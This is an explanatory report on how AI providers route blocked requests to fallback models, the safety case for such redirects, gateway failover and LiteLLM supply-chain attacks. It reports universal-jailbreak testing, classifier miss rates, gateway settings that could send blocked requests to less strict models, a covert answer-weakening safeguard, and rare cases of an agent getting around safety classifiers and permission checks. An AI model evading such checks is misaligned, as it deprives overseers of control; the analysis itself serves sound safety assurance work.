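Anthropic knowingly accepted many mistakes. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes its head of product management, Dianne Penn, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative". According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. After the launch, the company rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology and retrained the classifier on new data produced from them. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most everyday questions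 about symptoms or laboratory results now stay with Fable, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus.

This update changed which requests each model received without changing either model. Fable began to answer many medical questions that Opus had previously handled, so if a safety case had relied on Opus to answer them, its evidence would no longer have applied.

The fallback model has changed too, and it now depends on the subject.

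| Subject | Fallback at launch | Fallback in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 | An Opus model |
| Frontier model development | None (hidden limits) | An Opus model |

The system card for Fable 5 gave a simpler rule, under which blocked requests go to the most recent Opus model. By October, blocked cybersecurity requests no longer followed this rule and still went to Opus 4.8, although Opus 5 was available. The help page doesn't explain why. An operator therefore has to look up the fallback for each subject and check it again after each release.

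The classifiers also flag different requests in Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model states that Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5 but is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities. Its cybersecurity classifiers make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than Opus 5's.

### The safeguard that users could not see

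The hidden limits in the table applied to people building frontier language models. Willison (2026) and thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quote the original text of the system card, which Anthropic has since replaced. In that text, Anthropic said it would make Fable 5 less effective for such requests instead of falling back to another model, and that users would not see the safeguard. Its methods would include modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

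Anthropic disclosed the safeguard's existence, but only in one paragraph of a 319-page document, as Goldman (2026) points out in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. In the launch announcement, Anthropic promised to discuss each new safeguard in turn but covered only cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation.

A hidden limit of this kind is harder for an operator to deal with than a redirect. Each of the three methods changes the configuration, but the serving model is still called Fable 5, so a log of model names would look normal. The share of requests affected could also be much higher for the affected organisations than the overall average. If they had an average share of the traffic, 0.03% of all requests would be at least 30% of theirs. They were probably heavier users than average, which would lower the percentage, but an AI laboratory could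 still have received weakened answers to a substantial part of its questions without being able to tell which ones.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, as calling the practice "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, as calling it "secret sabotage". By 10 June Anthropic had told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible.

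Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it and it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and make very few mistakes. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives once the safeguard became visible. But the explanation omits the harm that secrecy did to people whose work was legitimate. They could not tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best, and would probably have blamed their own prompts.

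The changelog in the system card dates the correction to 11 June. Since then, the safeguard has triggered a fallback to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do. Anthropic also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard, because it no longer applied. The restriction remains in force, though Willison would have preferred the company to drop it.

### OpenAI's redirects in Codex

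OpenAI had introduced a redirect four months earlier in Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes monitoring for cybersecurity content that is harmful or carries a high risk of misuse. As in GPT-5's monitoring for biology, a fast classifier is followed by a reasoning monitor. OpenAI used the results to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, which its *Cyber Safety* identifies as GPT-5.2.

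At first, OpenAI applied the redirect mainly to whole accounts. If the monitors flagged an account, its owner could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity and joining a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. A mistake could therefore make a developer lose the better model for other work too, whereas a mistaken redirect in Fable 5 starts with a single message that the user can edit. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

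Looking at the whole account is still worthwhile because an attacker can divide a campaign into steps that look harmless one at a time, and only a record of the account's activity would connect them. OpenAI's analysis of past attacks led it to assess serious cyber risk by campaign rather than by single action. The drawback for assurance, as with usage limits, is that a tester with a new account may never encounter the fallback.

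OpenAI also acknowledged that the monitors could flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It asked users to report mistaken redirects through a feedback command, and expected only "a very small portion of traffic" to be affected, but gave no figure. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that mistakes are hard to avoid because a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from someone who has to fix them or someone who intends to exploit them.

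OpenAI began redirecting Codex requests before it added notices for users. When it published its explanation, only the latest alpha version of the Codex command-line program displayed a notice when the model changed, and OpenAI planned to update the other versions within days. Until then, someone using another version could have worked with GPT-5.2 without seeing a notice. API customers could find the responding model in their request logs. Unlike Anthropic with its hidden safeguard, OpenAI had announced the redirects and intended users to see each one.

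OpenAI changed how it handles suspicious requests for GPT-5.6. According to a June 2026 OpenAI help page, the user waits while the request goes through an additional safety check, then sees the chosen model's answer if it is safe. Otherwise, the user sees a message that the content cannot be shown. The user may also retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but Codex does not make this switch silently.

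Under the new system, a run of risky requests can still lead to temporary checks on everything the account sends to two of the GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. But a false positive now mostly causes a delay, and the model the user selected still answers. The new system is easier to assure because flagging an account no longer brings in a second model unless the user chooses one.

### Redirecting users in distress

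In 2025 OpenAI began redirecting sensitive ChatGPT conversations, such as those with signs of distress, to a reasoning model. It intended this model to be the more careful one, whereas the Codex redirect relied on a less capable model. The choice was plausible because gpt-5-thinking had resisted jailbreaks much better than the fast model in OpenAI's own tests. But those tests covered requests for disallowed content, and a model that reliably refuses such requests can still respond badly to a person in crisis.

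When OpenAI withdrew the router for free and Go users in December 2025, it relied on the default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, instead of this redirect. This approach is more robust if the default model is good enough, because it works even when no classifier detects the distress. For paying users, automatic switching for safety continued after the router was withdrawn.

### Four claims behind a redirect

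A safety case for a redirect needs four claims, whichever direction the redirect takes.

- The classifier catches the requests that matter.
- The fallback model is safe on the requests that it receives, which are riskier than average.
- The rule is active on every surface, meaning every app, interface and cloud service through which a user can reach the product.
- If the fallback model is unavailable, the request ends in a refusal.

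A short calculation shows how the claims depend on one another. Consider only dangerous requests. Let *a* be the share sent through surfaces where the rule is active, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *v* the share of caught requests for which no fallback is available. Let *h*_main, *h*_fallback and *h*_missing be the probabilities of a harmful answer from the main model, from the fallback model and when the fallback is missing. The overall probability of harm is then

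*H* = (1 − *ar*) × *h*_main + *ar* × [(1 − *v*) × *h*_fallback + *v* × *h*_missing]

The following figures are invented. The main model gives a harmful answer to 50% of the dangerous requests that reach it, and the fallback model to 5%. The classifier catches 90% of dangerous requests, and the routing rule is active everywhere. The fallback model is unavailable 2% of the time, and the product then refuses the request.

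| Situation | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| All four claims hold | 9.4% |
| The classifier catches only 60% | 22.9% |
| The fallback model is no safer than the main model | 49.1% |
| The rule covers only 80% of dangerous requests | 17.5% |
| A missing fallback returns the request to the main model | 10.3% |
| The same, during a complete outage of the fallback model | 50.0% |

Returning the request to the main model barely changes the average probability of harm, but it removes the protection during an outage. If the product refused the request instead, the probability of harm during the outage would be 5%, from the requests that the classifier missed.

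### What the classifiers catch

OpenAI set the fast classifier for Codex to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content in data resembling normal traffic. The reasoning monitor, tested on deliberately difficult examples, caught 77.8% of risky user prompts and 88.8% of risky responses. If these rates applied to the same traffic and the errors were independent, the two stages together would catch about 70% of the prompts (0.9 × 0.778) and 80% of the responses. The real rates are probably higher, because most traffic is easier to classify than the test set.

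In the difficult set, only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the responses that the monitor flagged were actually risky, so each correct flag on a response came with about three false alarms. OpenAI preferred false alarms to missing dangerous requests. That preference is easier to justify when a false alarm leads to a slower or weaker answer than when it affects a whole account.

Anthropic's launch evidence concerns resistance to attack. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, with or without any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Outside bounty hunters spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many requests, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. OpenAI's testers had found six complete universal jailbreaks for the Codex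 monitor in 1,375 hours, and the institute found one in about ten hours. The tests had different rules and targets, so the results can't be used to rank the two companies, but neither set of classifiers can be treated as a perfect barrier.

There is less evidence on how often Fable's classifiers miss dangerous requests in ordinary use. When Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August, it verified that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but in its announcement it quantified only the drop in fallbacks. A classifier that triggers 85% less often could be much more precise, but it could also miss more dangerous requests. An operator would need both the false-positive and false-negative rates to tell.

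Anthropic's billing rules roughly indicate where false positives are most common. In June it charged nothing for requests blocked before any output. It now charges for such blocks in biology, distillation and frontier model development, where it says false positives are rarest, but not in other categories. This suggests the cybersecurity classifier produces more false positives than the others.

A capable agent may also work around a control while trying to finish its task. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Together with even rarer cases of agents launched without permission checks, these made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate they hardly affect *r*, but they are a reason to monitor the agent's actions as well as the user's requests.

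### The fallback model on riskier traffic

Redirecting risky requests concentrates dangerous ones in the fallback model's traffic. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier flags 90% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it redirects 900 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones. About 8% of the fallback model's traffic is then dangerous, over 80 times the share in the product as a whole. A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic would therefore be far too low for the fallback model.

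Anthropic's main argument is that Opus is less capable. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 in tests of exploit development, and the company says that Opus 5 cannot give a malicious user as much help with biology as Fable 5 can. This supports the claim that the redirect keeps Fable's additional abilities out of reach, but it does not show that Opus answers every redirected request safely. Opus has its own blocking safeguards, but the outside partner that tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards found that they were more robust than Opus 4.8's.

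Anthropic reported that in its launch tests, its classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. However, it ran those tests in a mode that blocked the answer instead of passing the request to Opus 4.8. App users normally get the redirect, so for them the result describes only what Fable 5 contributes, and the product can still do whatever Opus 4.8 will do.

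OpenAI's tests similarly differed from the deployed product. Its outside testers spent 3,526 hours on versions of Codex that used models older than GPT-5.3-Codex and in which the reasoning monitor blocked risky content. The deployed product also redirected some traffic to GPT-5.2. The tests are useful evidence about the monitor, but they did not test the redirect.

GPT-5.2 was less capable in cybersecurity on some tests but not on others. The system card reports how the thinking version of GPT-5.2 performed on OpenAI's own simulated networks and in tests by Irregular, a security company.

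| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated networks, scenarios solved | 80% | 47% |
| Irregular, network attacks | 86% | 100% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 80% |
| Irregular, evading detection | 53% | 53% |

Irregular used different agent software for the older model, which may explain part of its lead. OpenAI's tests are also closer to the complete attacks that most worried the company. Still, three of the four results don't support the assumption that the fallback was less capable. OpenAI had a second reason to trust the fallback, because GPT-5.2's thinking version complied slightly better with the company's cybersecurity policy. A safety case should state whether it relies on the fallback model's lower capability or its better compliance, since an operator has to test the two differently.

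### The rule on different surfaces

According to Anthropic's help page, automatic switching works the same way across its apps, including Claude Code. The API works differently, and Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, set out the options in June 2026.

| Surface | After the classifier blocks a request |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's apps | Rerun on Opus by default; users can turn this off |
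| Claude API and Claude Platform on AWS | Refusal by default; operators can opt in to a rerun on Anthropic's servers |
| Amazon Bedrock, Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry | Refusal; a rerun needs code on the operator's side |
| Message Batches (bulk requests) | Refusal; no rerun on Anthropic's servers |

The lack of reruns on the cloud platforms was inconvenient but did not weaken the protection, because the classifier still blocked the request. However, two products built on "Fable 5" could respond differently to the same question, one with an answer from Opus and the other with a refusal. According to the system card, some Claude interfaces use a fallback that nobody can switch off.

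Classifier versions can also differ between platforms. Anthropic's apps and its own developer platform got a new biology classifier on 6 August 2026. In October, the help page still listed Bedrock, Vertex AI, Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS as due to get it later. Claude Platform on AWS had been among the first to get automatic reruns, so an operator cannot assume that a platform that was up to date in June will be up to date in August. The older classifier was broader, so the delay was probably safe but frustrating. If the update had closed a gap instead, the same delay would have left users of the cloud platforms less protected.

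An operator's settings can add another difference. The examples in the June documentation use Opus 4.8 as the fallback. An operator who copied that setting and never changed it would send blocked biology requests to Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's apps now send them to Opus 5. Evidence from one setup would not automatically apply to the other.

GPT-5.6 has a comparable gap, although OpenAI discloses it. Users can choose a quick retry with another model, Luna, which does not use the additional check. The gap is not necessarily dangerous, because OpenAI's policies and other safeguards still apply to Luna, but any argument that Luna is safe has to rely on those protections and on its lower capability.

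### When the fallback is missing

Anthropic's API documentation gives the best support for the claim that a blocked request does not go back to Fable 5 when no other model answers it. If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal. If every model on the operator's list declines, the user gets the last refusal. An operator that has configured no fallback also gets a refusal. A request with an outdated setting for the feature fails with an error.

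A redirect works only if the fallback model is available. Anthropic advises operators to reserve enough capacity on that model for the refusals they expect, because redirects can otherwise become refusals under heavy load. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page does not describe what Codex did when GPT-5.2 was unavailable, so it offers no comparable evidence of this problem.

On the API, the operator also takes on part of the responsibility. A refusal from Fable 5 arrives as a successful response with a code that marks it as a refusal, and it may contain no text. If the refund assistant's software checked only for errors, a customer could receive a blank message. It would be worse for the shop to treat the refusal as a fault and let the gateway try any other model in the pool. That would handle a safety decision as an ordinary failover, and the request could go to a model that nobody had tested on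 such requests. The shop can prevent this with a separate rule that sends refused requests to a short list of approved fallback models and finally to a member of staff.

The guarantee also applies only when the fallback model is unavailable, so it doesn't cover an unavailable classifier. OpenAI reports that each of its two Codex monitors was available over 99.9% of the time. When a monitor is unavailable, safety depends on whether the product waits, refuses or continues unchecked. The refund assistant continues unchecked when its classifier is late.

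A refusal may harm a person in distress. If the more careful model is unavailable, the product still has to respond, perhaps with a fixed message that offers crisis contacts and a way to reach a human. The fourth claim then has to include that response instead of a refusal, and someone has to test it as a separate configuration.

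## Switching provider when a service fails or is withdrawn

Unlike a redirect, failover depends on whether a service responds rather than on what a request contains, so it treats a question about opening hours and a demand for a $150 refund the same way. The switch usually takes place in the gateway, whose settings determine which model customers reach during an outage.

### How a gateway handles a failed request

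Zuplo, which sells gateway software, publishes its failover rules in detail. Its *Fallback Models* explains that an operator can give each app two fallback models, one for failures and one for used-up quotas. An ordinary chat request then goes through the following steps.

1. The gateway checks whether the request exceeds a usage limit. The limit can apply to the app, to a pool of apps or to the whole gateway.
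2. Within the limit, the request goes to the primary model. Over the limit, it goes to the quota fallback, or the gateway rejects it if the operator has not set one.
3. The gateway waits for an answer for up to 60 seconds by default. The operator can choose any value from one second to 300.
4. If the chosen model times out, the network fails or the host returns a retryable error, the request goes to the failure fallback.

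Retryable errors are those that may disappear on another attempt. Zuplo's list contains all codes from 500 upwards, which indicate a fault on the host's side. It also contains three codes from the 400s: 408 (the request timed out), 425 (it came too early) and 429 (too many requests). Most other codes in the 400s mean that the request itself is faulty, such as when a field is missing or a key is invalid, and do not trigger the fallback.

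Because step 4 applies to whichever model received the request first, an over-quota request can still end on the failure fallback. If a share *q* of requests is over quota, and the primary model and the quota fallback fail at rates *p*_main and *p*_quota, the failure fallback receives

(1 − *q*) × *p*_main + *q* × *p*_quota

Suppose 20% of the refund assistant's requests are over quota, the large model fails 0.5% of the time, and the older model used as the quota fallback fails 2% of the time. The failure fallback then receives 0.8% of all requests. A shop that looked only at the large model's outages would expect 0.5%. To test the path from the quota fallback to the failure fallback, the shop has to exhaust the quota and make the older model fail at the same time.

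The rules are narrower for requests in OpenAI's Responses format or Anthropic's Messages format. These move to the failure fallback only after a 429 error, not after a server fault or a timeout. Before switching, the gateway retries the primary twice, after 250 and then 500 milliseconds, and the fallback must serve the same format. A company that uses one of these formats could therefore configure a fallback and still get no failover when its host goes down. Testing failover with ordinary chat requests would not reveal the problem.

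Other gateways switch providers on different errors. Alibaba Cloud's gateway switches on any code in the 400s or 500s, so it also fails over when a host rejects a request as invalid or forbidden. If a host reports a safety block with such a code, the gateway sends the blocked request to the next service on its list. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, handles blocks separately. Its *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes how an operator can name a fallback for requests that violate a provider's content policy. An operator could use this to send blocked requests to one tested model, or equally to find a less strict model. LiteLLM's *Restrict Model Access* lists "models with different content policies" among the things an operator may want to look up.

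Error codes can also be wrong. According to the engineering blog Tech Trenches, OpenAI's Codex returned 429s for about fifty minutes on 2 June 2026 because a faulty internal rate limiter flagged legitimate requests. A gateway that responds to a 429 by waiting and retrying the same service would have kept using the faulty service throughout.

### The allow-list and the fallback rule

Many operators keep an allow-list of the models they have approved for an app. Under Zuplo's *AI Gateway Model Filtering Policy*, the gateway first checks the model that the application asks for, rejects the request if that model is not on the list, and attaches a fallback only after this check.

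Zuplo's *Fallback Model* concludes from this order that "a fallback can never widen what an app may reach". This is true of the models an application can choose, since it cannot get a forbidden model by requesting it and waiting for an error. But the fallback itself may still be unapproved, because the operator sets it in a separate rule that runs after the allow-list check. Zuplo's *AI Gateway Fallback Model (v2) Policy* says that the gateway validates each fallback against the provider catalogue, which contains every model the providers make available, and describes no check against the allow-list.

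Suppose the shop's list contains only the large model, and an engineer enters an untested model as the failure fallback. Under the documented rules, a refund request for the large model passes the filter. If the host then fails, the untested model answers. Running the fallback rule before the filter would not fix this in Zuplo, because the fallback rule needs an existing selection. Without one, it logs a warning and does nothing, which leaves the shop without failover.

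A safer design checks the allow-list immediately before every attempt, regardless of which rule proposed the model. Without that check, the shop can automatically compare its fallback settings with its allow-list, and raise an alarm when they differ, but it would need to do this often. Zuplo's *AI Gateway Policy Chains* explains that changes to an app's rules take effect without a new software release. A reviewer who reads only code changes would therefore miss a new fallback. The same documentation says that an app with no rules still serves requests, using the model named in each one.

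### What does not cross to another developer

Failover to another developer's model requires replacing much more of the safety case than failover to the same model on another host.

| | Same model, another host | Another developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Unchanged | Different |
| Safety classifiers | May be present, perhaps in another version | Only those that the new service runs |
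| Account monitoring | Depends on what the host shares with the developer | Starts without the account's history |
| Data retention | Set by the host's terms | Set by the new service's terms |
| Data location | Depends on the host's region | Depends on the new service's region |
| Prompts tuned to the model | Should still fit | Need new tests |

Moving to another host involves some risk because hosts can serve the same model differently, but the model's training and the operator's work on its prompts carry over.

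Much of a model's safety can depend on safeguards outside its weights. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a "defense in depth" strategy for that model. Its safeguards are meant to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop, and monitoring is meant to detect and stop the attacks that succeed. Anthropic also requires 30-day retention of customer data so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If a gateway sends a request to another provider, Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring do not cover it. If someone splits an attack between two services, each company has only part of the record.

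The other service may have stronger safeguards, but the operator needs evidence of that. Differences in terms can also cause problems in either direction. If the shop has promised to delete customers' messages after a week, using Fable 5 as a fallback would break that promise during every outage. A fallback in another country would send personal data there, perhaps for only half an hour, and the shop's privacy notice would have to allow it.

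Prompts are the easiest item to overlook, because the gateway can send the same text to any model. The refund assistant's system prompt might tell the model to "use judgement" for loyal customers. The shop may have spent weeks adjusting this wording until the large model applied it correctly, but with the same wording another developer's model could approve refunds after the return period.

The operator's own checks can keep working after the switch. Zuplo's gateway can inspect requests for confidential data and prompt injection (text that tries to override the operator's instructions) before it sends them to any provider. The $200 limit on the shop's payment server also applies whichever model is in use. A failover weakens a safety case based on controls like these less than one based on a developer's classifiers.

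### Exposure, and why outages overlap

Suppose the refund assistant handles 10 million requests a year and its main service answers 99.5% of them. The number that go to the fallback is

10,000,000 × (1 − 0.995) = 50,000

If all 50,000 requests were for refunds and the fallback wrongly granted 3% of them, it would issue 1,500 forbidden refunds. With steady traffic, 50,000 requests correspond to about 44 hours of complete outage.

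The fallback can fail as well. The probability that both services are down is

*P*(both) = *P*(main) × *P*(fallback | main)

where the last term is the probability that the fallback is down when the main service is. If the two were independent and equally reliable, this would be 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or 250 requests out of 10 million. If the fallback were down during a tenth of the main service's outages, it would be 5,000. The availability figures that providers publish cannot tell an operator which number is closer, because each describes one service alone.

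Models on the same service do not fail independently. Tech Trenches describes an incident on 25 October 2026 that affected five Anthropic models at once, from Mythos 5.1 down to Haiku 5.5, for half an hour. It was the fourth incident in under two days. A gateway that tried Opus, then Sonnet, then Haiku on Anthropic's API could have received three errors in a row. Cloud hosts have shared failures too. Azure's OpenAI service had an outage of about three hours across several regions on 29 May.

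Using different companies helps, but it doesn't guarantee that their outages will be independent. Tech Trenches also reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September. If three services were each available 99.5% of the time and failed independently, all three would be down together for about four seconds a year. One overlap isn't enough to tell how strongly their outages are linked, and the services may have been only partly down. Outages could be linked because competing services may rent capacity in the same data centres or depend on the same network suppliers. Failover may also link them, because when one large service goes down, thousands of gateways send their traffic to the same few alternatives.

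### When access is withdrawn

A developer can also withdraw a model that is working. Fable 5 had been available for three days when, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to it and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time and disabled both models for every customer to ensure that it complied, so operators using Fable 5 lost access that day. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, which the company considered narrow and no reason for a recall.

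Switching to another host did not restore access to Fable 5. Tech Trenches reports that Amazon, at Anthropic's request, revoked access to the model on its Bedrock service in all regions, and that GitHub suspended it in the Copilot coding assistant. Fable 5 returned to Copilot after nineteen days, or 456 hours, which is over ten times the yearly downtime of a service with 99.5% availability.

Tech Trenches argues that the only defence is a second model family that already passes the operator's tests. In June, however, an operator didn't need a second family, because Anthropic's other models remained available and a tested version of Opus could have taken over. An operator needs one when the problem affects the whole provider, as it did in the dispute between OpenAI and Cursor.

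Cursor makes a coding tool that offers models from several developers. After SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract to supply Cursor with models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed a cutoff of 12 November and said that Cursor would get no new OpenAI models before then. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and used a clause that let it cancel after a change of ownership.

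The cutoff never took effect. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily extended access past the deadline, then announced a new agreement on 2 December with stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family. Cursor had 76 days' notice, enough to test replacements, whereas customers of Fable 5 had none. Even so, anyone planning around the November deadline had to prepare for a switch that might not happen.

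Ordinary failover settings may not switch providers when a model is withdrawn. If a host answers requests for a withdrawn model with 403 ("forbidden") or 404 ("not found"), Alibaba Cloud's gateway switches to the next service, but neither code is on Zuplo's list of retryable errors. With Zuplo, the customer would get an error message until somebody changed the settings. That gives the operator a chance to choose a replacement, which may be in use for several weeks, but the operator should make this choice in advance and record it separately from the rules for outages. Developers announce planned retirements ahead of time, which leaves more room for testing.

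### The gateway as part of the system

The system boundary of a safety case separates the product from its surroundings. The gateway belongs inside that boundary, as two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026 show.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software. LiteLLM (2026) reports that the first upload was at 10:39 UTC and that the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Even this short period was dangerous, because systems that don't specify a version usually install the newest one automatically, and PyPI (2026) calculates that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installations did not specify a version.

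LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. Its *Security Update* (2026) lists isolated environments and stronger security checks among the improvements. Seven months later, LiteLLM was attacked again. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the October attack to a master key that LiteLLM had committed to a public code repository in May. The attacker used the key to steal three access tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, and went on to publish a malicious release on 21 October.

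The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports, from the project's own analysis, that the team had noticed the exposed key and marked it for revocation, but nobody revoked it. LiteLLM had also loosened its release approvals that week. Previously, an account tied to one device had to approve each release, but the change let any two engineers trigger and approve one. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it.

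The malicious version stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Ready-made installations labelled "main-stable" contained it for longer. The malware collected passwords and keys from the machine and tried to copy the credentials that a LiteLLM gateway stores for its model providers. The Vanguard USA cites the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads, and reports that within about four and a half hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which models they could reach.

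A gateway that can switch between five providers during an outage needs credentials for all five, so all the shop's keys are in one place. The October version also loaded tools for running further code. Someone who can run code on a gateway can read customers' messages, change which model answers or alter the answer, and none of this would show up in the evidence about the models.

The shop's safety case should therefore record the gateway's version and who can change its settings. Pinning the version would have kept new installations from picking up either attack automatically. So would waiting a day before installing any new release, since PyPI removed the malicious packages within two hours both times, but waiting also delays urgent security fixes. Checking signatures would not have been enough in October, because the attacker used LiteLLM's own release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*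 reports that the malicious packages were signed.

### Failing over or refusing service

The argument for failover is that customers need the product to work. Tech Trenches quotes Brightwave, which runs AI agents on a large scale, warning that without a shared router "every provider incident becomes a product incident". Brightwave says its service has stayed up while providers' status pages showed outages. Security specialists drew a similar lesson from the suspension of Fable 5. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Joanna Chen, head of security at the password manager Dashlane, recommends building systems that let companies switch models if necessary.

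The argument for refusing a request is that customers who see an error message know something is wrong, while those who get an answer from an untested model do not. An attacker may also prefer the fallback model, and could wait for an outage or use up the quota to cause a switch. Zuplo warns that if an app does not require a key, anyone who knows its address can spend its budget. An outsider could therefore move every customer of such an app to the quota fallback.

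For losses that money can repair, the shop can compare the two costs. Let *h* be the probability that the fallback grants a forbidden refund, *L* the loss and *d* the cost of making the customer wait. Failing over is better when

*h* × *L* < *d*

Suppose that *L* is $40 and that a delay costs the shop 50 cents in goodwill and staff time. Failover then makes sense if *h* is below 1.25%. The shop doesn't know *h*, but it can set an upper bound by testing. By the formula for clean trials, 239 refund requests without a failure bring the bound below 1.25% at 95% confidence. This is far fewer than the 2,995 needed for the shop's main claim, so testing a fallback well enough to use in an outage may take fairly little work. The tests must use the prompt, tools and filters that the fallback will have in service.

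The comparison works badly when the harm is severe or irreversible. An operator whose main model has strict safeguards against biological misuse should not send biology requests that raise this risk to an unprotected model just because the average loss looks small. But refusing can also cause serious harm, for example if nurses rely on the product during a night shift. An operator whose users depend on the product in this way needs a tested fallback before launch, and a procedure for working without AI if the fallback also fails.

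Many products can also keep part of the service running. During an outage, the refund assistant's fallback could answer questions and record refund requests without access to the tool that issues money. Staff would approve the refunds later. The fallback could not pay out a refund, but it could still promise one that the policy forbids, so this setup needs testing.

Whether to switch also depends on the trigger. When the quota runs out, the tested model still works and the shop can pay for more of it, so the case for an untested substitute is weak. In a short outage, most refunds can wait. After a withdrawal, *d* rises each day customers go without an answer, but the shop has time to run its 239 tests. It could refuse automatic refunds on the first day, test a replacement and switch once the results are good enough.

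## One model name served in different ways

Failing over to the same model on another host can change the service even though the weights stay the same, because each host decides how to store the weights, how to run them and how to turn their output into an answer. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of hosts that serve open-weight models, lists quantization, context windows, safety wrappers and protocol implementations among the things that differ, and concludes that a model's name "is not a sufficient operational unit".

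### How a host turns weights into an answer

When the refund assistant sends a request, the host does roughly the following.

1. It arranges the system prompt, the conversation and the tool descriptions into one long text, following the model's chat template. The template adds markers that show where each speaker's part begins.
2. It puts the request in a batch with other customers' requests, so that the chips can process them together.
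3. Its inference engine, the software that runs the model, calculates a probability for every possible next token.
4. It picks a token according to the sampling settings, then repeats steps 3 and 4 until the answer is complete.
5. It searches the text for tool calls and passes them to the shop's software in a fixed format.

Hosts can differ at every step. If a host's template puts the shop's system prompt in the customer's message, the model may give the refund policy no more weight than the customer's own words. If the software that reads tool calls fails on an unusual refund amount, the assistant may promise the refund even though the payment server never received the request.

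Batching and inference engines cause smaller differences through rounding. The common 16-bit format bf16 cannot represent 257, so 256 + 1 gives 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. Chips usually add at higher precision, which makes the errors much smaller, but the order of the additions still depends on the chip, the engine and the batch. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several hosts with random sampling turned off. The answers never exactly matched those from the same models on the researchers' own machines.

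Quantization changes a model's weights by storing them at lower precision. In a typical 4-bit version, every weight becomes one of sixteen values, and each group of 64 weights shares a scale that sets the distance between the values. If that distance is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Including the scales, this takes about 4.5 bits per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 gigabytes to about 39. The host needs fewer chips, and the model usually keeps most of its ability.

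Hosts do not always state the precision they use. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 endpoints offering one of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts. Four endpoints advertised 16-bit weights, 15 advertised 8-bit, eight advertised 4-bit, and ten stated no precision.

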